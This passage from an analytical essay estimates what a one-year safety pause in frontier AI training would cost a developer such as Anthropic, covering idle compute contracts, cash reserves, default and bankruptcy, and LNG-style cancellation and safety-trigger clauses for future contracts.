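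| $ billion | Tight market | Glut |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier's income from new tenants | 18.0 | 4.0 |
| Payment needed to cover its loss | 2.0 | 16.0 |
| Payment at 19.5 cents on the dollar | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| Supplier's gain or loss at that rate | +1.9 | −12.1 |

In a tight market, the gas precedent supports a settlement of about 10 to 20 cents on the dollar. The supplier would be better off, and the developer would save at least $16 billion compared with leaving the machines idle. But if the developer could sublease the machines for $18 billion, it should pay no more than $2 billion to end the contract. A supplier whose contract lets it collect the full payment and also rent out the machines would have little reason to settle, unless it feared a lawsuit over the double payment or wanted the developer's next order.

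In a glut, the developer probably couldn't settle for 20 cents on the dollar. Gas producers accepted such losses when pipelines were close to insolvency and FERC was pushing both sides to settle, and neither would be true for a solvent developer that chose to pause. Its suppliers would be more likely to let it pay late than to accept less. If they let it pay $10 billion of the $20 billion one year late, at the 9% interest on Anthropic's notes to Broadcom, the delay would cost $0.9 billion. The developer could also ask for a make-up right, which would let it use the capacity it had paid for but not used once training resumed.

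The negotiations could easily outlast the pause. Gas exposure had passed $5 billion by the end of 1983, and almost six years later $2.3 billion was still unresolved. A developer with only a few large suppliers could move faster, but for a one-year pause it would still need to start negotiating months before it stopped training. That would mean telling Google, one of its closest rivals, about the pause in advance.

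## Paying for capacity that stands idle

The developer has to pay in full for machines it isn't using unless its suppliers agree to accept less. An outsider can judge whether the developer can afford this by comparing the bills due during the pause with its cash and expected income.

### Anthropic's reserves

Sean takes the figures for Anthropic's reserves from the November 2 amendment. The company had $95.6 billion in cash and $36.3 billion in short-term investments, and it could borrow another $14.8 billion under existing credit agreements. The total, $146.7 billion, was 2.1 times the $69.8 billion then due over the next 12 months.

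Anthropic has since raised about $91.6 billion from its November share offering and about $26.0 billion from a private sale of shares to seven companies, before fees (Anthropic 2026). Adding these sums to the cash and investments gives $249.5 billion, compared with $70.7 billion due in the 12 months after September.

A cautious test leaves out the undrawn credit, because lenders can usually refuse new loans to a borrower that has broken the terms of the agreement. The credit may therefore be unavailable when the developer needs it.

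The test should also use cash flow instead of reported profit. Anthropic reported a loss of about $80 billion in the first half of 2026, but Tully explains that most of it came from convertible notes (debt that can turn into shares), whose value rose with the company's. That increase used no cash, and operations brought in $3.93 billion over the same six months. Mowshowitz calculates that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion of it.

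Anthropic's revenue was $17.0 billion in the third quarter, a rate of $67.8 billion a year. That is slightly less than the year's compute bill, so the company has to keep growing to pay it out of income. According to its prospectus, as quoted by Kahn, Anthropic must "expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments.

Anthropic also has to pay salaries and other costs besides compute. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) gives Anthropic's adjusted operating margin for the third quarter as 15%. With $9.9 billion spent on compute, that implies other costs of about $4.6 billion a quarter, or $18.2 billion a year. The table uses these figures to estimate what Anthropic would have left after 12 months.

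| Revenue compared with the third quarter | Revenue over 12 months, $ billion | Shortfall, $ billion | Left of the $249.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 67.8 | 21.1 | 228 |
| 30% lower | 47.5 | 41.4 | 208 |
| None | 0 | 88.9 | 161 |

Anthropic could therefore pay its bills for a year even with no customers. If its revenue stayed at the third-quarter level, the money would last until about the end of 2030, despite the much larger payments due from late 2027. This estimate leaves out further TPU capacity for which Anthropic has no fixed commitment, and any spending above its minimums.

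The six-week delay that Anthropic announced in November is small by comparison. The capacity it freed was worth $1.2 billion by the highest estimate, which is less than half a percent of Anthropic's cash and investments.

### OpenAI needs new money

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Third-quarter revenue | $17.0 billion | $10 billion |
| Adjusted operating result | Profit of about $2.5 billion | Loss of $10.9 billion |
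| Operating loss including stock pay | $0.6 billion | About $13.5 billion |
| Cash and short-term investments | $131.9 billion before its share sales | Not published |
| Compute payments due in 12 months | $70.7 billion | Not published |

The revenue figures aren't fully comparable, because Anthropic reports the full amount of sales made through partners, while OpenAI sometimes reports only the part it keeps. This accounting difference is too small to explain the difference in losses.

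OpenAI expects to burn $45 billion in cash in 2026, roughly 80% more than it had forecast, and another $40 billion in 2027, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026). Stan's *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (2026) reports a projected cash burn of $278 billion from 2026 to 2030.

OpenAI has to raise much of this money from investors, who have become harder to persuade. In October it cut the target for its funding round by $10 billion to about $20 billion, after some investors reduced their commitments during a fall in AI shares (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI funding round target cut to $20bn as investors pull back*). A week later, it was reported to have raised $11 billion, probably as part of the same round (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*). It was still trying to complete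 the round in December. OpenAI also has no credit rating from the major agencies, which makes borrowing expensive (Financial Times, cited in Dina, 2026, *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’*).

At the $40 billion burn expected for 2027, the full $20 billion would last six months. OpenAI expects about $105 billion of revenue that year, which implies spending of about $145 billion. If a long pause held revenue at September's rate of $50 billion a year and spending didn't fall, OpenAI would burn $95 billion a year, and the $20 billion would last two and a half months.

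That is a severe case, since OpenAI could cut some costs and may be able to cancel some contracts. It could also draw on its existing cash, though outsiders don't know how much it has. Even so, it could pay for a long pause only if investors kept funding it, and many of them invest because they expect growth.

### Amodei on being wrong by a year

In Patel's February 2026 interview, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Amodei explained how a developer can ruin itself by buying too much compute. He said that Anthropic's revenue had grown about tenfold a year and had reached an annual rate of about $10 billion. If that growth continued, the rate would reach $100 billion by late 2026 and $1 trillion a year later.

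Data centers take a year or two to build or reserve, so Anthropic would have to order compute long before it knew whether the revenue to pay for it would arrive. Buying $1 trillion of compute a year for five years would cost $5 trillion. If revenue came to only $800 billion a year, Amodei said, "there's no hedge on earth that could stop me from going bankrupt".

A one-year delay would leave revenue at $100 billion at the end of 2027, a tenth of the annual computing bill. If there were no delay but revenue grew fivefold each year instead of tenfold, it would reach $250 billion, a quarter of the bill.

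Amodei therefore buys less computing capacity than the most optimistic forecast would justify and accepts that Anthropic may have to turn customers away. He regards high profit margins as a buffer against mistakes, and suspects that some competitors haven't worked out the risks they are taking.

His caution also cost money, because Anthropic had to rent $5.0 billion of expensive short-term compute in the third quarter. Steady tenfold growth from $10 billion would have put revenue at about $42 billion a year by the middle of that quarter, but it was actually running at $67.8 billion.

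A pause can have the same effect as overestimating growth. If a developer's revenue stops growing for a year while its suppliers keep delivering compute on schedule, the developer ends up with enough compute for a much larger business.

### The example developer's full year

If the example developer stops all capability work for a year, it has $20 billion of capacity to resell after serving customers and supplying its safety researchers. Most of the developer's costs are in the earlier estimates for a tight market and a glut.

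The cost table also includes an assumed loss of revenue. The developer expected revenue of about $120 billion for the year. As its models age, it cuts prices for its existing customers by 10%, which costs it $12 billion.

| $ billion over the year | Tight market | Glut |
|---|---|---|
| Freed capacity | 35 | 35 |
| Paid for by extra customers | −10 | −10 |
| Used for safety research | −5 | −5 |
| Recovered through resale | −18 | −4 |
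| **Idle cost** | **2** | **16** |
| Safety research | 5 | 5 |
| Lost revenue | 12 | 12 |
| **Total cost of the pause** | **19** | **33** |

The idle cost is what the developer pays for the resale capacity and doesn't recover. In the tight market, this is $2 billion, all for unrented machines. In the glut, it is $16 billion, of which $10 billion is for unrented machines and $6 billion is lost by renting out the others for less than the developer pays.

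This cost differs from the pause's effect on the developer's cash. The developer had planned to pay for the $35 billion of research capacity, which would have brought in no revenue that year. A pause doesn't raise that bill, and it lets the developer earn revenue from some of the machines.

In Amodei's simplified model, an AI developer spends $100 billion on compute and uses half of it to serve customers, who pay $150 billion. The developer has $50 billion left before other costs, whether the other half trains new models or sits idle.

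The example developer's other costs come to $32 billion if they are the same share of revenue as Anthropic's. Without a pause, it would have $18 billion left at the end of the year. With a pause and the 10% price cut, it would have $34 billion left if it resold capacity in a tight market, or $20 billion in a glut. If it resold nothing, it would have $16 billion left, $2 billion less than without the pause.

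A profitable developer can pay for a year of idle research machines as long as it keeps most of its revenue. The next table shows what happens if it has to cut prices further, assuming it starts the pause with $20 billion in cash.

| Price cut for existing customers | Cash flow in a tight market, $ billion a year | How long the cash lasts | Cash flow in a glut, $ billion a year | How long the cash lasts |
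|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | +34 | Cash grows | +20 | Cash grows |
| 30% | +10 | Cash grows | −4 | 60 months |
| 40% | −2 | 120 months | −16 | 15 months |
| 50% | −14 | 17 months | −28 | 9 months |

A 40% cut is possible, because Anthropic's launch of Claude Opus 5.5 brought a cost reduction of that size. In a glut, the developer could barely survive a 40% cut for the length of the pause, and with a 50% cut it would run out of cash after nine months.

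The table assumes that customers stay and pay less. If they leave instead, the developer probably won't sell the extra $10 billion of capacity either. In a glut with a 30% loss of revenue, the cash would then last 17 months instead of 60.

How quickly customers would leave is uncertain. Patel suggested that a developer that stopped training would make a profit for about two months before its margins disappeared. Amodei said that a company that never trained another model would fall behind and lose its customers. But OpenAI's revenue rose by almost 50% in the third quarter of 2026, when it paused some of its training in August and again in September. Bloomberg attributed the growth to new models, price cuts and AI agents. OpenAI had those models ready to sell, so its growth is evidence that a short pause need not hurt revenue immediately, but little evidence about the effect of a year-long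 pause.

How many months the developer's cash will last also depends on when its bills fall due. If half of the $20 billion of resale capacity is under cloud contracts with a true-up at the end of the year, the developer could owe up to $10 billion in a single month. An outsider who divided its cash by its average monthly spending would miss this.

### Costs that last after the pause

| Cost | When it ends |
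|---|---|
| Idle machines | When training resumes |
| Extra compute for safety research | When the developer decides to reduce it |
| Discounts to tenants | When the last sublease ends |
| Interest on postponed rent | When the developer has repaid the rent |
| Expensive replacements for capacity it gave up | When new long-term capacity arrives, often 12 to 18 months after the order |
| Lower prices and lost customers | When new models bring the revenue back, if they do |

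Lost revenue is the most dangerous of these costs because compute bills keep rising. Anthropic's payments average about $117 billion a year after the first 12 months, two-thirds more than in those 12 months. If the example developer's bill also rose by two-thirds, the developer would owe about $116 billion in the year after the pause.

Suppose the developer's revenue is still at the reduced level of $108 billion that year, because its new models take time to train and sell. With other costs of $29 billion, it would lose $37 billion. Its original $20 billion plus what it had left from the pause would give it $54 billion at the start of the year in a tight market, or $40 billion in a glut. That money would last about 17 months in a tight market or 13 months in a glut.

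The developer would have had a surplus of about $30 billion in that second year if its revenue had grown as fast as its compute bill. The pause would therefore do more financial damage after it ended than while it lasted. A developer can reduce this risk by ordering less capacity for the year after a possible pause, or by keeping a model nearly ready to release when the pause ends.

The developer could also raise more money by selling new shares, if investors remained confident. Anthropic was worth about $1.4 trillion in early December 2026, so selling new shares worth a little over 1% of the company would raise $16 billion, which is the example developer's entire idle cost in a glut. But a long pause could lower the share price, and Anthropic would then have to sell a larger part of the company to raise the same amount.

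### If the developer stops paying

Large contracts usually give a customer that misses a payment extra time to pay, with interest. If the customer still doesn't pay, the supplier can often suspend its service. The example developer earns $120 billion of revenue on $35 billion of serving capacity, or about $3.4 billion for every $1 billion of capacity. If it withheld payment for idle research machines and the supplier shut down its serving machines too, it could lose far more than it saved.

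A missed payment can also make later payments due immediately, if the contract has an acceleration clause. Suppose a developer leases chips for $2 billion a year and stops paying with four years left. The owner could demand the remaining $8 billion at once. The claim is usually smaller, because contracts and courts often reduce it to account for early payment and the rent the owner can get from someone else. Adjusting only for early payment, at a 9% discount rate with rent due at the end of each year, would reduce the $8 billion to about $6.5 billion.

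Defaulting on one contract can put a developer in default on others. Loan agreements often contain a cross-default clause, which lets a lender demand repayment when the borrower defaults on a different debt. A developer that stopped paying only its least useful supplier could then face claims from several creditors at once.

A supplier that ends the contract can sue for damages. The earlier estimates for the example developer's unused capacity ranged from $2 billion to the full $20 billion.

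Before going that far, the two sides would probably negotiate. A supplier can agree not to enforce its rights for a few months in return for interest, a partial payment or collateral. Some of Anthropic's suppliers have an extra reason to be patient, because they own shares in the company that would lose value if it defaulted. Google, Microsoft, Broadcom and AMD were among the seven buyers in its $26.0 billion private share sale. But the whole sale was small compared with the $121.3 billion minimum commitment in Google's contract alone, so Google would probably care more about the contract than its shares.

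A developer that can't pay may file for bankruptcy. Chapter 11 of the US Bankruptcy Code lets a company keep operating while it reorganizes, and creditors generally have to stop trying to collect. Suppliers usually can't end a contract just because the customer filed, but the customer has to pay for what it uses from then on.

The developer can then ask the court to let it reject unwanted contracts, as Columbia did. The supplier gets its machines back, but its claim for damages usually has no collateral behind it, so it may receive only part of what it is owed.

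The developer has to keep or reject each contract as a whole. If one agreement with Google covers both the machines that serve customers and the machines for training, the developer can't keep one group and drop the other, as it could with separate contracts. To keep a contract, it also has to make up any payments it has missed.

A landlord's claim for future rent can't exceed the rent for one year or for 15% of the remaining lease term (up to three years), whichever is greater. If a data-center lease has 19 years left at $100 million a year, the landlord can claim about $285 million of the $1.9 billion in future rent. The limit covers only real estate leases, so it doesn't apply to companies that rent out chips or cloud services.

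Bankruptcy can also allow resale that the contract forbids. A court can often let the bankrupt company transfer the contract to a new customer, as long as that customer can show that it will pay.

A developer that could afford its bills would have trouble using bankruptcy protection. In 2023 a federal appeals court dismissed the bankruptcy of LTL Management, a company that Johnson & Johnson had created to handle lawsuits over its talc products, because LTL was not in financial distress. A court would probably also dismiss the case of a developer with Anthropic's reserves that filed only to escape the cost of a pause.

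Bankruptcy could end the pause. Managers of a bankrupt company have to protect its value for creditors, who may want it to resume training or sell its models. A rival could then buy the model weights and continue the work the developer had stopped.

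## Writing room for a pause into new contracts

A developer can avoid some of these costs by negotiating a right to pause into new contracts. Anthropic can't cancel most of its existing deals, as KSL reported, but it still has terms to settle for the TPU capacity it expects to add from 2028. Liquefied natural gas (LNG) contracts are a useful model because buyers have long bargained for this kind of flexibility.

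### How LNG contracts let buyers take less

LNG is natural gas cooled to a liquid so that ships can carry it. Export plants cost billions of dollars, and lenders finance them, like data centers, on the basis of long-term contracts. King & Spalding's *Re-examining the Take-or-Pay Obligation in LNG Sale and Purchase Agreements* (2015) explains that take-or-pay terms give sellers the predictable income that lenders require. These terms are still standard. *The new AIEN long-term LNG SPA* (Tiller, Lazarovitch and Quigley, 2025) describes an industry model contract from October 2025 that uses them.

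Quantity tolerances give buyers a little flexibility. Pipeline & Gas Journal (2012) describes two contracts that let a buyer miss the agreed quantity by up to 2% without being in breach. Some contracts also let the buyer raise or lower its quantity from year to year, but Bracewell's *LNG SPAs* cautions that this flexibility "comes at a price".

Even a small tolerance could help with a short pause. If compute suppliers forgave shortfalls of up to 2%, the example developer could save up to $1.4 billion a year, more than the $1.2 billion of capacity that a six-week delay to its large training runs frees. But an LNG contract can restrict why the buyer uses its tolerance. One filed with Cheniere Energy Partners' *Form 8-K* (2011) limits it to operational matters involving the tanker, "without regard to Gas markets or other commercial considerations". A developer would need wording that lets it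 use the tolerance for safety decisions.

The same contract gives the buyer, a subsidiary of the Spanish company Gas Natural Fenosa, a much larger right. It can take no gas and pay only a fixed charge of $2.49 per million British thermal units (MMBtu). It owes this charge on the full yearly quantity of 182.5 million MMBtu however much it takes, which comes to about $454 million a year. For each MMBtu it does take, it also pays 115% of the US gas price.

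The buyer can cancel any cargo without giving a reason if it does so by the 20th day of the month two months before loading (June 20 for an August cargo). It then owes only the fixed charge, but it permanently loses the gas. If it cancels later, it owes damages, minus what the seller earns by selling the gas elsewhere.

### The cancellations of 2020

LNG buyers used this right on a large scale in 2020, when the coronavirus pandemic cut demand. The benchmark price in northwest Europe fell to $1.337 per MMBtu on May 28. If US gas cost $1.70 that day, a buyer under the 2011 contract would have paid $1.96 per MMBtu on top of its fixed charges to take a cargo, and lost about 62 cents of that, not counting shipping. Canceling a typical cargo of 3.5 million MMBtu would have saved the buyer about $2.2 million, though it would still have owed $8.7 million in fixed charges.

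S&P Global Platts' *No US LNG cargoes canceled from Cheniere terminals for December* (2020) counted at least 175 canceled US cargoes for loading between April and November, including about 44 for June, 45 for July and 40 for August, the peak months. Gas deliveries to US export plants fell from about 8.6 billion cubic feet a day at the start of the year to 3.3 billion by July, less than half of capacity, according to RBN Energy (2020). By late October, prices in Asia had more than tripled from their April low, and buyers canceled no cargoes for December.

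Cheniere, the largest US exporter, did well despite the cancellations. Cheniere (2021) reports $969 million of revenue from canceled cargoes in 2020, about a tenth of its total. It exported 391 cargoes, down from 429 in 2019. Its adjusted earnings before interest, taxes, depreciation and amortization were $3.96 billion, within the forecast of $3.8 billion to $4.1 billion that it had kept unchanged during the cancellations (Hart Energy, 2020). The cancellation fees protected its income, but these earnings were 35% higher than in 2019 mainly because Cheniere had opened new production units.

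### Why compute needs a different fee

Copying the LNG formula into a compute contract would save the developer very little, whereas canceling saves an LNG buyer more than half the price. If US gas costs $3 per MMBtu, the buyer in the 2011 contract pays $3.45 for gas and $2.49 in fixed charges. Canceling avoids the gas charge, which is 58% of the total. The seller can accept this because it no longer has to buy the gas.

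When a developer stops using its contracted machines, the supplier saves mainly on electricity. An H100 uses about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, that costs 11 cents an hour, or 4% of the $2.64 hourly rent in May 2026. A fee that covered all the supplier's other costs would leave the developer paying 96% of the rent.

To be useful in a pause, the fee has to be low enough that the supplier depends partly on finding another customer. The supplier will want payment for taking that risk.

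### Clauses to ask for, and their price

A right to defer a tranche lets the developer take a block of capacity later than planned. A deferral costs the supplier little if it hasn't ordered the chips. If it has already bought $1 billion of chips that last five years, a six-month delay costs it $45 million in interest at 9% and $100 million in depreciation. A supplier would charge about $145 million for a deferral that late, and much less for one requested before it orders the chips.

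A developer could also ask to carry unused spending forward, as gas buyers do with make-up rights. The supplier would then have to provide capacity later that it could otherwise sell. King & Spalding notes that LNG sellers often promise only reasonable efforts to supply the make-up gas, set a deadline for taking it, and may charge the buyer if the price has risen. A promise of reasonable efforts would be worth little to a developer that resumed training during a shortage. The developer should ask for reserved capacity and expect to pay for the reservation.

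Gas contracts use "carry forward" for a different right, which credits a buyer for taking more than its minimum. The model *Gas Sale and Purchase Agreement* (2025) includes both rights. If a developer with a minimum commitment of $10 billion a year spent $12 billion one year, this right could reduce the next year's minimum to $8 billion. That would suit a developer that grows quickly and then pauses. The supplier would lose some guaranteed income, so it would probably limit how much credit the developer can build up.

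A right to sublet lets the developer look for tenants without asking the supplier's permission each time. The supplier loses control over who uses its machines and may lose customers to the developer, so it would probably want to approve tenants, bar subletting to its own customers and take a share of the rent.

A right to cancel for a fixed fee is harder to price. In the earlier resale estimates, new tenants cover 90% of the cost in a tight market and 20% in a glut, so to break even the supplier needs a fee of 10% of the cost in a tight market and 80% in a glut. But a developer that could also sublet would sublet in a tight market and cancel only in a glut. The supplier would therefore ask for a fee close to 80%, or accept a lower fee and charge more for the capacity every year.

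### Suspending on a safety trigger

A safety trigger is an event, defined in the contract, that lets the developer suspend its payments. No public compute contract appears to contain one. This is weak evidence about private contracts, because very few compute contracts are public. The 33 exhibits that Rijo lists from Anthropic's October 2026 S-1 filing include a chip lease but no cloud service contract. Anthropic's redactions could also hide a safety trigger.

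A clause in the 2011 LNG contract could serve as a starting point. If the buyer can't export a cargo because the government has withdrawn an export permit, the buyer can cancel the cargo after the normal deadline without paying damages, as long as neither the buyer nor its customers were at fault. The buyer still owes the fixed charge.

A pause clause in a compute contract would list the events that trigger it, such as a government order, the theft of model weights, or a finding that a model has crossed a danger threshold in the developer's published policy. It would also specify who confirms the event, which machines the developer can give up, how long the suspension can last, and what fee the developer pays in the meantime. It should also specify when the developer gets the machines back, since the supplier may have rented them to someone else.

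The supplier's loss during the suspension is its usual income from the machines minus the fee and any new rent. It would cover this loss by charging a higher price in ordinary years.

### When flexibility pays for itself

Suppose the example developer can add such a clause to the $20 billion of capacity that it would have to resell or leave idle in a one-year pause. It pays 5% more, or $1 billion, every year, and in a pause it can return the capacity for a 20% fee, or $4 billion.

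In a glut, the developer would lose $16 billion on this capacity without the clause, so the clause saves it $12 billion. In a tight market, it would lose only $2 billion by reselling, which is less than the fee, so it wouldn't use the clause. The clause breaks even at this chance of a pause in any given year:

break-even chance = yearly premium ÷ saving if a pause happens

If a pause would certainly coincide with a glut, the break-even chance is 1 ÷ 12, or about 8%. If a glut and a tight market are equally likely, the average saving is $6 billion and the break-even chance is about 17%.

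| Chance of a one-year pause | Expected saving if there is a glut, $ billion | Expected saving if either market is equally likely, $ billion |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 5% | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| 10% | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| 20% | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| 30% | 3.6 | 1.8 |

The developer compares these savings with the $1 billion premium. Shorter pauses make the clause harder to justify. A three-month pause would save a quarter as much, so even in a glut the chance of a pause needed to break even would rise to 33%.

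In a glut, the supplier receives the $4 billion fee and $4 billion from new tenants instead of $20 billion, so it loses the same $12 billion that the developer saves. The supplier can calculate this loss, and if both sides agreed on the chance of a pause, a fair premium would leave the developer no better off on average. The clause makes more sense if the supplier can find tenants more easily than the developer could, or if the developer thinks a pause is more likely than the supplier does.

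The clause can also be worth buying as protection against running out of cash. In the earlier example of a glut with a 50% price cut, the developer's $20 billion of cash lasted nine months. With the clause, it would last 14 months, long enough to get through the pause.

A developer that pays $1 billion a year for the right to pause also gives outsiders better evidence that it might pause than a developer that only says it would.

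### Mixing long and short contracts

A developer can get similar protection by buying some of its capacity on short contracts, which it can drop or let expire, but this is expensive. According to Cape Fear Advisors, Anthropic attributed the fall in its adjusted operating margin from 19% to 15% in the third quarter of 2026 primarily to short-term compute.

Anthropic hasn't published the price difference. If short-term capacity costs 25% more, the example developer would pay an extra $5 billion in an ordinary year to buy the same $20 billion of capacity on contracts with 90 days' notice. In a one-year pause, it would pay $6.25 billion during the notice period and nothing afterward, which is $9.75 billion less than the $16 billion it would lose in a glut under long contracts. To break even, the developer would need to expect about a 34% chance of a pause each year, or 16% if short-term capacity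 cost only 10% more.

Short contracts are therefore an expensive way to insure against a pause alone. But they also protect the developer if customers buy less than expected or better chips arrive, so the risk of a pause doesn't have to justify the whole premium.

They carry a risk of their own, because the supplier can usually leave as well, perhaps before the developer's long-term replacement capacity arrives.

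Staggering the end dates of long contracts is cheaper. If the example developer's $70 billion a year were under five-year contracts that expired evenly over time, contracts worth $14 billion a year would end during a one-year pause. Since they would end at different points in the year, letting them lapse would save about $7 billion during the pause. This works less well for a fast-growing developer, because most of its contracts are new.

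### Objections from suppliers and outsiders

A developer that decided for itself whether a safety trigger had occurred could claim a safety concern whenever its sales fell, so the contract could have an outside body certify the trigger. Embedded evaluators could do this, because they would already know the developer's models. But they depend on the developer for access, so a supplier would want a say in choosing them. The contract could also require the developer to stop the same work on every supplier's machines, so that it couldn't use the trigger to drop only its most expensive contract.

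If a pause must be certified, a developer with a serious concern that it can't yet prove might have to keep paying until the certifier agreed. The LNG approach avoids this because the developer pays a fee and doesn't have to give a reason. The developer could ask for both rights, with a lower fee for a certified pause. The supplier has some reason to accept the lower fee, because a certified safety pause is less likely than an ordinary cancellation to come when the machines are hard to rent out. That advantage would disappear if several developers paused together.

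Suppliers also have to repay their own lenders, who may object to a pause clause. Forkast reports $71 billion of debt in companies set up to buy chips and lease them to Anthropic. In the LNG market, when European buyers wanted prices that shifted more of the risk to US sellers, Energy Intelligence (2020) warned that this "may not sit well with lenders". Anthropic has told investors that if its suppliers' financing becomes more expensive, capacity may be "delayed, repriced, reduced, or not delivered". A pause clause that worried lenders could therefore lead to higher prices or to late or missing capacity, on top of the clause's stated premium.

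Cheniere's experience in 2020 suggests that lenders can accept cancellation if the fee is high enough. The 20% fee in the example is probably too low. If a supplier needs 70% of the contract price to service its debt and could earn 20% from new tenants in a glut, the fee has to be at least 50%. At that fee, the clause would save the example developer $6 billion instead of $12 billion, and the break-even chance in a glut would double to about 17%. A bank guarantee could cover part of the gap, though the bank would charge for it. A supplier such as Google, which doesn't depend on one customer's payments to service its debt, might charge less for the clause.

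Easier exits could also increase displacement, because the supplier can rent the returned machines to the developer's rivals. When buyers canceled LNG orders in 2020, export plants made less because prices were too low to sell it elsewhere. In a tight compute market, by contrast, the supplier would find new customers quickly. The developer could pay a higher fee for a promise to keep the machines off or away from other developers' capability work. Where the supplier could already reuse idle machines, a suspension clause with such a promise could reduce displacement.
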